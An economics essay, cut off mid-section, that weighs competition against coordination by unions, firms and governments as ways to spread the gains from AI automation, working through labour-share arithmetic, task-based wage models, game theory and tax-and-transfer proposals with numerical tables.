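# Coordination versus competition as routes to a broadly shared outcome from automation

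## What a shared outcome means, and who would have to coordinate

Automation is the use of machines or software, including AI, to do tasks that people did before. It tends to raise what an economy can produce, but it can also move income from people who live on wages to people who own the machines. Economists, unions, companies and governments disagree about what has to happen for most people to end up better off. Some expect competition to spread the gains, since firms cut prices to win customers and raise pay to win staff. Others think the gains will spread only through coordination, meaning any arrangement, binding or voluntary, in which several parties choose together what each would otherwise choose alone.

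The Swedish payments company Klarna is a small example of the problem. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, its revenue grew 104% while its headcount fell 49%, according to results Klarna (2026) published in February. The company credits AI, though a push into banking and the American market also lifted revenue. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that about a fifth of the staff leave each year, and that Klarna is shrinking through these departures rather than through layoffs. Its employees' pay has risen by nearly 50%.

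The employees who stayed at Klarna clearly gained. The people it would otherwise have hired did not, and they appear in no company figure. Shareholders also fared poorly. By February 2026 the stock had lost about 59% since its flotation the previous September, and in November Klarna (2026) reported a net loss of $65 million for the third quarter. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has described the wage bill in two ways. Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff* quotes him promising "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual", while in HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* he expects total wage costs to stay flat. Because revenue has doubled, even a flat wage bill would be about half as large a share of revenue as before. Whether that counts as sharing the gains depends on how a shared outcome is defined.

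### Three meanings of "broadly shared"

A broadly shared outcome can mean that everyone can buy more than before, that workers keep their share of total income, or that many people continue to own and control the productive assets.

Workers can earn more in absolute terms even as their share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, adjusted for price changes, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is then 60%. If automation raises output to 150, workers earn more than before only if their share stays above 40%, because 40% of 150 is 60.

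| Labour share afterwards | Wages | Capital income | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 60 | up 50% |
| 45% | 67.5 | 82.5 | up 12.5% |
| 40% | 60 | 90 | none |
| 35% | 52.5 | 97.5 | down 12.5% |

The break-even share is the old share divided by the factor by which output grows. If output rose tenfold from a starting labour share of 60%, workers as a group would gain with any share above 6%. Someone who expects explosive growth therefore has less reason to worry about a collapse in the labour share than someone who expects modest growth. Much of the argument over automation is about how much output will grow.

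These figures are totals, so they don't show who gains and who loses. Total wages can rise from 60 to 67.5 while a tenth of the workforce loses its livelihood. A Pareto improvement, in economics, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any real wave of automation meets this standard without some form of compensation.

Who controls the assets is a separate matter from how income is divided. Two economies could both end at 67.5 for workers and 82.5 for owners, but in one, millions of households hold the shares through their pensions, while in the other, a dozen founders hold nearly all of them. Those founders can decide where to invest, whom to fund in politics and whether to keep paying for anything they have not had to promise. A public wealth fund, which holds company shares or other assets for all citizens, could pay everyone a good dividend even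 if wages had almost vanished. Everyone would gain although the labour share was close to zero, and whoever ran the fund would have control.

### How machines move wages

The standard account of why the labour share might be 45% rather than 35% begins with the marginal product, the output added by one more unit of labour or capital. Under perfect competition, each unit earns its marginal product. A firm keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more than she costs, and if it pays her less than she adds, a rival can profit by offering her more. Where workers have few employers to choose from, competition for them is weak and pay can be below the marginal product.

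The wage therefore depends on what the last worker hired adds, which can be very different from what the average worker produces. A warehouse full of robots may ship more per employee than ever, even though one extra employee would add almost nothing. If a machine does exactly the same job for $5 an hour, no firm has a reason to pay a person more than that.

Competition between sellers also matters because it determines who gets the savings from automation. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) cites a New York Times account of internal documents, which says robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 US employees by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item it delivers. Amazon disputes the account, responding in The Washington Times (2025) that only some people inside the company expect cuts on that scale. If the saving is real, Amazon could keep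 it unless strong rivals pushed it to pass the saving on in lower prices.

Most current work on automation and wages adds to this a model built on tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave it its best-known form. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, some of which go to labour and some to capital. Firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply, and automation moves the boundary between the two. Three things then happen to workers:

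- People lose the tasks that machines take over and must compete for the tasks that remain. This is the displacement effect.
- Production gets cheaper, so firms sell more and need more labour for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect.
- New tasks may appear in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

In this model, automation always lowers the labour share but can raise or lower wages. In the simplest version, every task takes an equal slice of spending. If people do 60 tasks out of 100 and machines take over 15 of them, the labour share drops to 45%. If output then rises by half, from 100 to 150, wages rise from 60 to 67.5, as in the table. If output rises by only a tenth, to 110, wages fall to 49.5. The machines that hurt workers most are therefore mediocre ones, just cheap enough to replace people but not good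 enough to make anything much cheaper. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that a machine's productivity alone does not determine what happens to wages, because new tasks elsewhere can raise the demand for labour. If machines do every task, the labour share falls to zero in the version of the model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025).

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a formula for how productivity and displacement affect wages. When AI capital grows by 1% and everything else stays fixed, the wage changes by (1 − α)s − ρs per cent. Here α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, s is the weight of AI in the combined input of AI and labour, and ρ measures how easily AI replaces people, reaching one when the two are perfect substitutes. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement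 effect. The labour share falls whenever ρ is above zero, and the wage itself falls if AI and labour are perfect substitutes. If α is a third, wages rise as long as ρ is below two thirds, so when ρ is between zero and two thirds, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

That formula leaves out new tasks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes them and finds that the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks arrive and about 60% if they fully balance automation. The simulation assumes that new tasks are as productive as the old ones and takes their number as given, so it is evidence of how much the labour share depends on new tasks, but not that they will come. In the simulation, a higher labour share also leads to somewhat lower output, because households that live on wages save less than owners do and the economy accumulates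 less capital.

### What competition guarantees

Two theorems of welfare economics make the hope placed in competition precise. According to the first, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient result, in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This holds only under demanding conditions. There must be a market for every good and every risk, everyone must know what they are trading, and nobody may have the power to set prices. There must also be no externalities, which are harms or benefits to outsiders that prices don't reflect.

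An efficient outcome can be unfair. Suppose the economy ends up in the bottom row of the table, where workers have 52.5 and owners have 97.5. If nothing is wasted, this outcome is efficient, because any further gain for workers must come from owners. But the move to it was not a Pareto improvement, because workers lost 7.5 while owners gained 57.5. Owners could give workers 10, which would leave workers better off than before automation and owners with a gain of 47.5. Market trade won't produce this payment, because owners would receive nothing in return.

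The second theorem addresses this gap. Competitive markets can produce any efficient result, including a very equal one, if a government first redistributes what people own and then leaves prices alone. This theorem also has conditions. The redistribution must take the form of fixed sums that do not depend on how much people work or invest, and real taxes rarely work that way. Production must also be free of large economies of scale. AI fits this condition poorly because a large model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy.

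People therefore have two separate reasons to act collectively. The first is that a condition of the first theorem fails, so the market leaves possible gains unrealized and joint action could in principle benefit all sides. The second is that people dislike the result even though the conditions hold. Changing it then requires somebody to give something up, so the problem is more about power than mutual benefit.

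### Games that call for different remedies

Even when everyone could gain from acting together, they may fail to do so. Two simple games from game theory describe most of the obstacles relevant to the debate over automation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy, because it gives a player more whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1. Some economists argue that competing firms which lay off workers are in this position, because each saves on its own wages but reduces sales for all of them. Promises do not help, because each player still does better by breaking them. A penalty of more than 1 for defecting, imposed by a law, a tax or an enforceable contract, changes the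 payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. *Social Dilemmas* lists how players rank the outcomes in each game, and only the top two places differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, and ranks joint cooperation second. In the stag hunt, that order is reversed. Nobody wants to cheat, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. If half a stag is worth 3, a hare 2 and nothing 0, waiting makes sense only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wrote a book about the game, *The Stag Hunt*, sees in it a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and thinks social philosophy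 has neglected it in favour of the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is easier to solve, because players who trust each other need no policing, and they can build that trust through talk, public commitments and a visible track record.

Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can use a move to reward or punish what the other did before. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against a partner who never forgives gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation can hold up if the chance of another round is at least one half. But permanent defection is stable too, so cooperation still depends on trust. In the forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski suggests asking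 of any apparent prisoner's dilemma whether it repeats, whether reputation could weed out bad actors and whether contracts are possible. This is sound advice, but repetition works where players can see each other's moves and expect to meet again. A company that hopes to win a whole market at once has little reason to fear the next round.

Misidentifying the game can lead to the wrong remedy. A voluntary pledge will not hold in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and heavy enforcement is unnecessary when people only need reassurance that others will cooperate. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, whose interests are not counted in the players' payoffs. Firms that undercut each other's prices are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits their customers, and if the firms learn to cooperate, they form a cartel and customers pay more.

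### Who would coordinate

Workers can coordinate with one another through a union at one employer or through bargaining across a whole industry. An employer can easily replace one worker who refuses a bad offer, but not all of its workers together. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* starts from this point and argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. But if a union wins a good deal at one firm, that firm may lose business to cheaper rivals. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* therefore argues that union membership is sometimes not enough and that bargaining by sector can help.

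Firms can also coordinate on safety, profit sharing or the pace of automation. They know their own technology better than any regulator does. But they also have the most to gain from a cartel, so competition law restricts their agreements.

A government can act for its citizens by taxing, paying benefits, setting rules or holding assets. Unlike the other two groups, it can compel people who would rather not take part, so it can change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and order a transfer that no owner would volunteer. But its power stops at the border. Capital can leave, and governments that lower taxes to attract it weaken each other. The remaining option is agreements among governments. No higher authority can enforce these, so they must rely on repeated dealings, reputation and whatever penalties the members can impose on one another.

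Five views of automation differ on which of these groups, if any, has to act. Defenders of competition hold that rivalry for workers, customers and investors will spread the gains by itself, and that most attempts to steer it will shrink them. Supporters of free markets with taxes and transfers want firms to automate as they please while a government redistributes part of the proceeds. Critics of excessive automation argue that competing firms replace more workers than is good even for the firms, so the decision to automate itself needs correcting. Advocates of organised labour trust neither the market nor later compensation, and want workers to bargain over wages and technology while employers still need their labour. Proponents of wider agreements believe that AI companies and countries are racing one another, so none can share generously unless its rivals accept the same terms.

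## The case for leaving distribution to competition

People who would leave distribution to competition argue that a firm with rivals, generous or not, has little choice but to pass its savings on through lower prices and higher pay. On this view, the gains from automation reach most people as customers and workers, and a council of firms, unions or ministers that tried to distribute them would mostly hinder this.

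### Lower prices

In a simple example, a product costs every firm $10 to make, including a normal return to investors, and sells for $10. One firm buys machines that cut its cost to $8. While it is the only firm with such machines, it can charge $9.90, win customers from its rivals and keep nearly the whole saving. Then a rival buys similar machines and charges $9.50, a newcomer charges $9, and the price eventually settles near $8, which gives buyers nearly all of the saving.

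The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 how much of such savings innovators keep as what he called Schumpeterian profits, the profits a firm earns above the normal return on capital because it has innovated. He treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of production. He assumed that the innovator keeps some fraction of the gain at first and that this fraction shrinks as imitators arrive, and he estimated the initial fraction and its rate of decline from data on American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at the start, and that share shrank by about 20% a year, to less than 1% after ten years. Over the whole life of an innovation, they captured about 2.2% of its value to society. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a minuscule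 fraction.

The 2.2% figure is probably the best single number in favor of competition. But it is an average over half a century in which imitators caught up fast, and a rival that must first spend billions on training a model may need longer. If innovations are worth $50 trillion, 2.2% is still $1.1 trillion, and a few shareholders might hold most of it. Low prices also help people in proportion to what they can spend, so someone who has lost her wage gets little from them.

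Cheaper goods also create jobs elsewhere. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) reason that firms replace people with machines when this lowers costs, so prices fall and customers can buy what they bought before with money left over. Customers spend that money on many other things, which creates work in both old and new occupations. Caselli and Manning admit that this reasoning "might not be watertight", which is why they built a model.

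### Why better machines should raise the average wage

The core of their model is older than the current debate. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, published a simple version in 1965, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) retells. Suppose an economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital. One unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. The wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r* and the good sells for 1. Competition drives profits to zero, so cost equals price:

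w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes half an hour of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10%. Capital costs 0.44 including interest, which leaves 0.56 for half an hour's work, so the hourly wage is 1.12. A better machine then cuts the capital needed to 0.3 units. Producers would make a profit at the old wage, so they expand and bid for workers until the wage reaches 1.34 and the profit is gone. If an invention instead cuts the labour needed from 0.5 to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 1.40. Workers get the entire gain in both cases because savers will supply any amount of capital at 10%, so only labour is scarce.

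Simon saw one way an invention could lower wages. It might need less labour but more capital, and the demand for capital might push interest rates up sharply. If labour falls to 0.4 hours, capital rises to 0.45 units and the interest rate rises to 40%, the wage is about 0.93. Much of the later dispute is about that interest rate.

Caselli and Manning, unaware of Simon's version, proved the result for an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. They assume constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), a constant interest rate, and perfect competition. Under these conditions, any improvement in technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. It also raises the average real wage, as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show investment goods getting relatively cheaper. If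 workers can move freely between occupations, everyone gains, because people would leave any occupation whose pay fell behind.

For an economy with one good, the proof starts from constant returns, under which payments to inputs add up to total output. The wage bill therefore equals output minus the cost of materials and capital. When technology improves slightly, firms buy more machines and materials, but at the margin these add only as much output as they cost. Labour therefore receives all the extra output that the existing inputs now produce. The labour share can still fall, because the capital stock may grow faster than the wage bill.

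Caselli and Manning acknowledge that their result can fail. If robots needed a rare earth metal in fixed supply, its owners could take the gains that would otherwise go to workers. A constant mark-up over cost does not undermine the result, but a new technology that lets firms raise their mark-ups can lower wages. The result would also fail if robots became identical to people, because labour would no longer be scarce.

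### The same machines with little capital and with plenty

A worked example brings out how much depends on the supply of capital. It uses the production function from Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, with all productivities at one:

Y = (K/J)^J × (L/(1 − J))^(1 − J)

As in the simplest task model, capital earns a share of income equal to J, the share of tasks that machines do, and workers earn the rest. There is one unit of labour, and in the long run savers supply any amount of capital at a return of 0.5 per unit. Setting cost equal to price then gives a long-run wage of 2 to the power J/(1 − J).

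At first machines can do 30% of tasks. Then an advance in AI raises this to 60%.

| | Before | After, with the old capital stock | After, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines can do | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks machines actually do | 30% | 54% | 60% |
| Capital | 1.15 | 1.15 | 8.5 |
| Return on capital | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Output | 1.92 | 2.15 | 7.07 |
| Wage | 1.35 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
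| Labour share | 70% | 46% | 40% |

Defenders of competition have the right-hand column in mind. There, the wage more than doubles, from about 1.35 to 2.83, even though the labour share falls from 70% to 40%, because the economy becomes nearly four times as large. But this requires first building more than seven times the original capital stock.

Until then, the middle column describes the economy. Firms want to automate 60% of tasks but have only 1.15 units of capital. They bid up the return on capital from 0.5 to 1.0, where a machine costs as much as a person for the same task, and automation stops at 54%. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks and their wage falls by a quarter, even though output is 12% higher and the income of capital owners has doubled.

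The first additional machines don't raise the wage, because firms use them to automate the rest of the 60%. The wage begins to climb only when capital passes 1.5, and it gets back to 1.35 when capital reaches about 2.5. If the capital stock grew by 5% a year, the wage would take about 16 years to get back to that level and about 41 to make its full gain. At 10% a year, it would take about 8 and 21 years. The high return on capital should encourage investment, which would speed the recovery, but a worker who is 50 when the machines arrive could well retire before her wage recovers. Caselli and Manning compare only the first and last columns, and they say that they do not model the transition.

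The same reversal appears in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, in which Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) fitted a task model to European Union data. They let machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. When capital could adjust freely, output grew by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. When the capital stock was fixed, wages fell by 9 to 10%. Bastani and colleagues qualify the favourable case, in which capital adjusts freely, by warning that many economies automating at once may push up the return on capital worldwide.

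*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gives more reason for hope about wages. In its model, wages fall once the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, reaches a certain level, and existing estimates are below that level. But those estimates describe machines that were worse at replacing people than the ones now being debated, so they are less reassuring than they seem.

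### Whether the return on capital comes back down

The economist Benjamin Moll commented on the Digitopoly post that he and two colleagues had a project that would overturn Simon's result. That project became *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022). In textbook models, families keep saving as long as the return on capital exceeds what they need to make waiting worthwhile, so the return always comes back to the same level. In *Uneven Growth*, fortunes instead vanish at random, as happens when owners die without passing on their wealth. Someone has to rebuild each lost fortune from nothing, so people will hold a larger capital stock only if the return stays permanently higher.

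Automation increases the demand for capital, so in this model it permanently raises the return to wealth. Part of the gain that Simon assigned to workers goes to owners, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run. In the worked example, if the return settled at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the long-run wage would be 2.15, which is well short of 2.83 but still a large gain. Workers would end up worse off than before only if the return stayed above about 0.82.

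Caselli and Manning treated a rising interest rate as hypothetical because they saw no reason why technology should make people less patient. In *Uneven Growth*, the rate can rise without any change in patience. Moll and colleagues also estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although yields on safe government bonds fell. A fixed return is therefore the hardest assumption to defend, and the promise of higher wages depends on it most. If the return rises, the expected wage gain shrinks, and a large enough rise would eliminate it.

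### When a falling labour share goes with higher wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, although many people treat it as bad for workers by definition. The average wage equals the labour share times output per hour. Automation lowers the labour share but raises output per hour, so the wage may peak at some labour share. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, this wage-maximising share depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

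The worked example is consistent with the theorem. With capital at 1.15, wages are highest when workers do about 76% of tasks. Workers were already doing only 70% when the new AI arrived, so more automation could only lower their wages. With capital at 8.5, wages are highest when workers do about 48% of tasks. If an economy has plenty of machines, keeping people on tasks that machines could do wastes the machines, and part of the loss comes out of wages.

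Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. For the United States, where they have 66 years of data, a 1% fall in the labour share (say from 60% to 59.4%) goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which by their estimate slowed wage growth.

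The theorem is more reliable than these numbers. In the formula that Autor and Kausik fit to the data, the effect on output grows with the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and that logarithm changes if one counts capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. An estimate that depends on the choice of units can't show which side of the peak a country is on. Autor and Kausik also note that their result covers only a labour share that falls because of new technology or more capital. If the share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall too and nothing makes up for the loss.

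### Work for people when machines are better at everything

So far people have kept their jobs in tasks that machines cannot do. Defenders of competition also use trade theory to argue that people could still have work if machines were better at every task. A country can gain by importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself, because this frees its workers to do something more valuable. The gain comes from comparative advantage, which means having the lower opportunity cost, or giving up less of other things to do the job.

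Suppose an hour of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, can produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or 20 tax returns. A person completes one return an hour. The AI is 20 times as fast, but each return it prepares costs $50 in lost research, so a person who charges $40 per return gets the work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that people run out of time and AI runs out of compute. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues that an employer may keep hiring a person for a job that a robot would do better, as long as compute has more valuable uses elsewhere.

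The tax preparer's income now depends on the price of compute. If chips become so plentiful that another hour of compute would add only $100 of research, a machine-prepared return costs $5, which caps what she can charge. She keeps her comparative advantage, but her hourly income falls by at least 87%. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the general objection that comparative advantage implies some human work will remain valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who did much to popularize the argument recently, complains in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that readers took him to be promising well-paid work for everyone, when he had said only that it was possible. The argument's strength under full automation will depend on how fast compute grows relative to the valuable things it can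 do.

The trade analogy also has a subtler problem. Countries trade finished goods, whereas the steps of a job depend on one another. A clerk may be much better than AI at the second of three steps. But if AI does the first and third, somebody must check its work before she starts and again at the end. If AI does all three, only one check is needed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that, however large a person's advantage at one step, for some costs of the neighbouring steps it is cheapest to give that step to AI. Comparative advantage in a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will get to do it.

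### Private bargains through AI agents

Externalities are one cause of market failure, but the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many of them privately if bargaining were easy. A factory and its neighbours would agree on a price for the smoke, and the factory would pollute only if the smoke was worth more to it than clean air was to them. In practice, the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal are too high, so governments set general rules.

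In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that AI could change this. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. A delivery lorry's agent would see a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. Ten thousand people who live near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting more emissions. People would still coordinate, but they would make agreements case by case, and no central authority would have to design them.

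*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, also expects the agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, and argues that the results will depend partly on whether agents can work across platforms or only inside one. The British research agency ARIA has a programme on the subject, and its thesis (Obadia, 2026) describes agents that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. Some friction is useful, however. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI has made it trivial to send thousands of tailored job applications, and an application that takes no effort to write no longer shows that the applicant wants the job.

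Krier concedes that a bargain depends on who holds which right at the start. If residents have a right to clean air, a polluting factory pays them, and if the factory has a right to pollute, they pay the factory. Poor people may also sell a right cheaply because they need the money now. He calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice to be made through democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and perhaps issue vouchers so that everyone can afford a good agent.

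This concession matters a great deal for automation. An employee usually has no right to her job beyond her contract, so a firm that wants to replace her doesn't need to buy her consent, even if her agent could negotiate easily. Easier bargaining would help workers combine and compare offers while employers still want their labour, but it would get them paid for being replaced only if the law first gave them a right they could sell.

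### Who can still lose, and what the state should do

None of this guarantees that every worker will gain. Caselli and Manning write that a majority could lose even as the average wage rises, and that employers might not hire some kinds of labour at any wage. Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980 and found lower real wages at the bottom and in the middle of the distribution. People who lose their livelihoods during the transition have no claim on those who gain later. Caselli and Manning note that the winners could compensate them through taxes, and that taxing other workers would be enough, without a tax on robots. Those who rely on competition alone look to mobility rather than compensation.

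If people can change occupation easily, the gains in one line of work spread to the others. This is a reason to make retraining cheap, to let people take their pensions and health insurance from job to job, and to drop licences that keep outsiders from doing work they could do well. A worker who can leave can also bargain harder with an employer that underpays her. But Caselli and Manning assume free movement between occupations over whole careers, with people choosing a trade when they start out. That assumption fits a 50-year-old translator less well.

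Free entry plays the same role in product markets. Nordhaus's 2.2% depends on imitators, and the wage result fails if mark-ups rise with technology, so the state should make it easy to start a rival firm and hard to buy one up. Open models also make entry easier, because a newcomer can download, adapt and run one instead of training its own. Krier sees a growing number of developers, falling costs and more companies able to customise models, and he expects users to abandon an agent that serves them badly. The worked example suggests that faster planning approval also matters. Wages recover only as fast as the capital stock grows, so taking years to approve a power line or a factory prolongs the bad period for workers.

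Many defenders of competition oppose taxes on capital for the same reason. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that savers who insist on a certain return after tax will build less capital when a government taxes that return, and that workers then bear the cost in lower wages. In the long-run column of the example, a 20% tax on capital income would raise the return before tax from 0.5 to 0.625, shrink the capital stock from 8.5 to 4.9 and cut the wage from 2.83 to 2.02. Even if the government gave all the revenue to workers, they would have only 2.63. Both this argument and the promise of higher wages depend on savers insisting on a fixed return. If Moll and colleagues are right that savers accept different returns in the long run, owners would bear some of the tax, and competition would also raise wages less than Simon thought.

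Advocates of competition most fear coordination by people who are already in a strong position. An agreement among AI companies to slow down or share their profits could turn into a cartel. Professions and local groups can do similar damage through the law. Krier observes that a few motivated homeowners can block a building that would benefit thousands of people who never organise, and that special interests usually end up capturing broad rules. He proposes making obstruction expensive by requiring a coalition that vetoes a project to reimburse everyone else for what they lose. Under that rule, a profession that kept AI out of its field would owe its customers the difference in price.

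## The case for free markets with taxes and transfers

Supporters of free markets with taxes and transfers would let firms automate wherever it is profitable, and have the state tax part of the resulting income and pay it to the people who lose from automation. They mostly agree that competition makes the economy larger, but they don't expect it to provide for a 50-year-old translator whose work is automated. They see no need to slow automation to protect her when the government could send her money.

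Suppose a robot can do a job for $6 an hour that a worker does for $10, and her next best job pays $8. If the robot replaces her, the firm gains $4 an hour and she loses $2. Transferring $3 an hour from the firm to her leaves each of them $1 better off. A tax of $5 an hour on the robot would save her job but eliminate the combined gain of $2. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) traces the general principle to a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under broad conditions, a government should tax what people earn and consume, not the machines that firms use in production.

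But if her next best job in this example paid only $5, she would lose $5 and the firm would still gain only $4, so no transfer could leave both better off. Much of the argument for this view is about how often the gain exceeds the loss.

### Insurance that nobody could buy

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, begin with a thought experiment in which people can buy insurance against new inventions before they know whether they will become workers or innovators. Most would want a policy that paid out if a machine made their skills worthless. When the machine arrived, the winners would be contractually obliged to pay the losers, and everyone would welcome the invention. In their view, people who oppose compensation in the name of free markets fail to see that a complete set of markets would include such insurance.

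They give several reasons why no such insurance market exists. Workers would have to buy the policy before anyone saw the danger, because once insurers think AI is likely to cut wages, the premium is high and paying it is itself a loss. For someone working today, her grandparents might have had to sign the contract. The contract would also have to cover inventions nobody had yet described. The natural sellers are the innovators, who know much more than workers about what is coming. An innovator who had signed away all his gains in advance would also have little reason to invent anything.

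The last problem also applies to taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz answer that if Bill Gates had known from the start that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion, he would hardly have worked less. This is plausible for enormous fortunes, but we can infer little from it about an ordinary investor deciding whether to finance a warehouse. The insurance argument also depends on a contract that nobody signed, so it will not persuade people who think only actual agreements create obligations.

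### Where the money would come from

A small calculation based on their model shows who could pay. Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and there are 100 units of each. Output is then 100, of which workers receive 50 in total and owners of capital receive the other 50. Suppose 21 machines are then added, each of which does exactly what a worker does.

| | Before | After |
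|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Income of workers | 50 | 45.5 |
| Income of owners of the old capital | 50 | 55 |
| Income of owners of the new machines | 0 | 9.5 |

The owners of the old capital gain 5 without having done anything, because their buildings and equipment now have more labour to work with. Taxing 4.5 of this windfall and giving it to workers would restore the workers' income and still leave those owners ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that when the number of added machines is very small, the workers' loss exactly equals these owners' gain under any production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

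A tax on such a windfall does not discourage investment, because the capital already exists. But this holds only if the tax office can tell old capital from new and owners do not expect the same treatment next time.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect that in the long run, if firms can build as many machines as they like and the machines can do people's work, growth will depend on scarce things that nobody can make more of, such as land. The owners of land would then collect the gains. Taxing them does not reduce the amount of land, so the state could again compensate workers without reducing output. Where direct transfers are impossible, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest shortening patents, which would bring cheaper goods to the public sooner but slow innovation somewhat.

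Compensation can still fail if taxes and payments waste so much output that workers end up worse off than they started. Other faults in the economy can also make an invention leave everyone worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz mention farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods drove down food prices and farm incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what the cities made.

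Innovators as a group have good reason to support redistribution, because workers who lose from a technology may vote to stop it. But each innovating company adds little to inequality on its own, and it gains by avoiding taxes and lobbying for lower rates. Innovators therefore face something like a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is a tax law that binds them all.

### A tax that leaves no class of worker worse off

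Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculate how large the transfer would have to be. In most models AI is a kind of capital that simply arrives. Theirs, published in July, includes the people who build it, and sorts workers by their relation to AI:

- Substitutable workers, such as customer-service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can take over.
- Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere.
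- A third group, including nurses and managers, does neither, and its pay rises in line with output.

Once firms use AI, they can buy an hour of work from either AI or a worker it can replace, so the two must cost the same. As AI improves, its price falls, and that worker's wage falls with it. Pay for workers who complement AI rises faster than output, because AI companies and other firms compete for them.

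The simplest version leaves out the third group. It has equal numbers of substitutable and complementary workers, the two groups matter equally in production, and only complementary workers build AI. Let *A* be the productivity of AI, scaled so that firms start to use it at *A* = 1. Substitutable workers then earn 1/(2√A) and complementary workers earn √A/2.

| Productivity of AI | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
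|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Substitutable wage | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Complementary wage | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Tax on complementary wages that keeps the others at 0.50 | 0% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Tax on complementary wages that gives everyone the same income | 0% | 38% | 44% | 47% |

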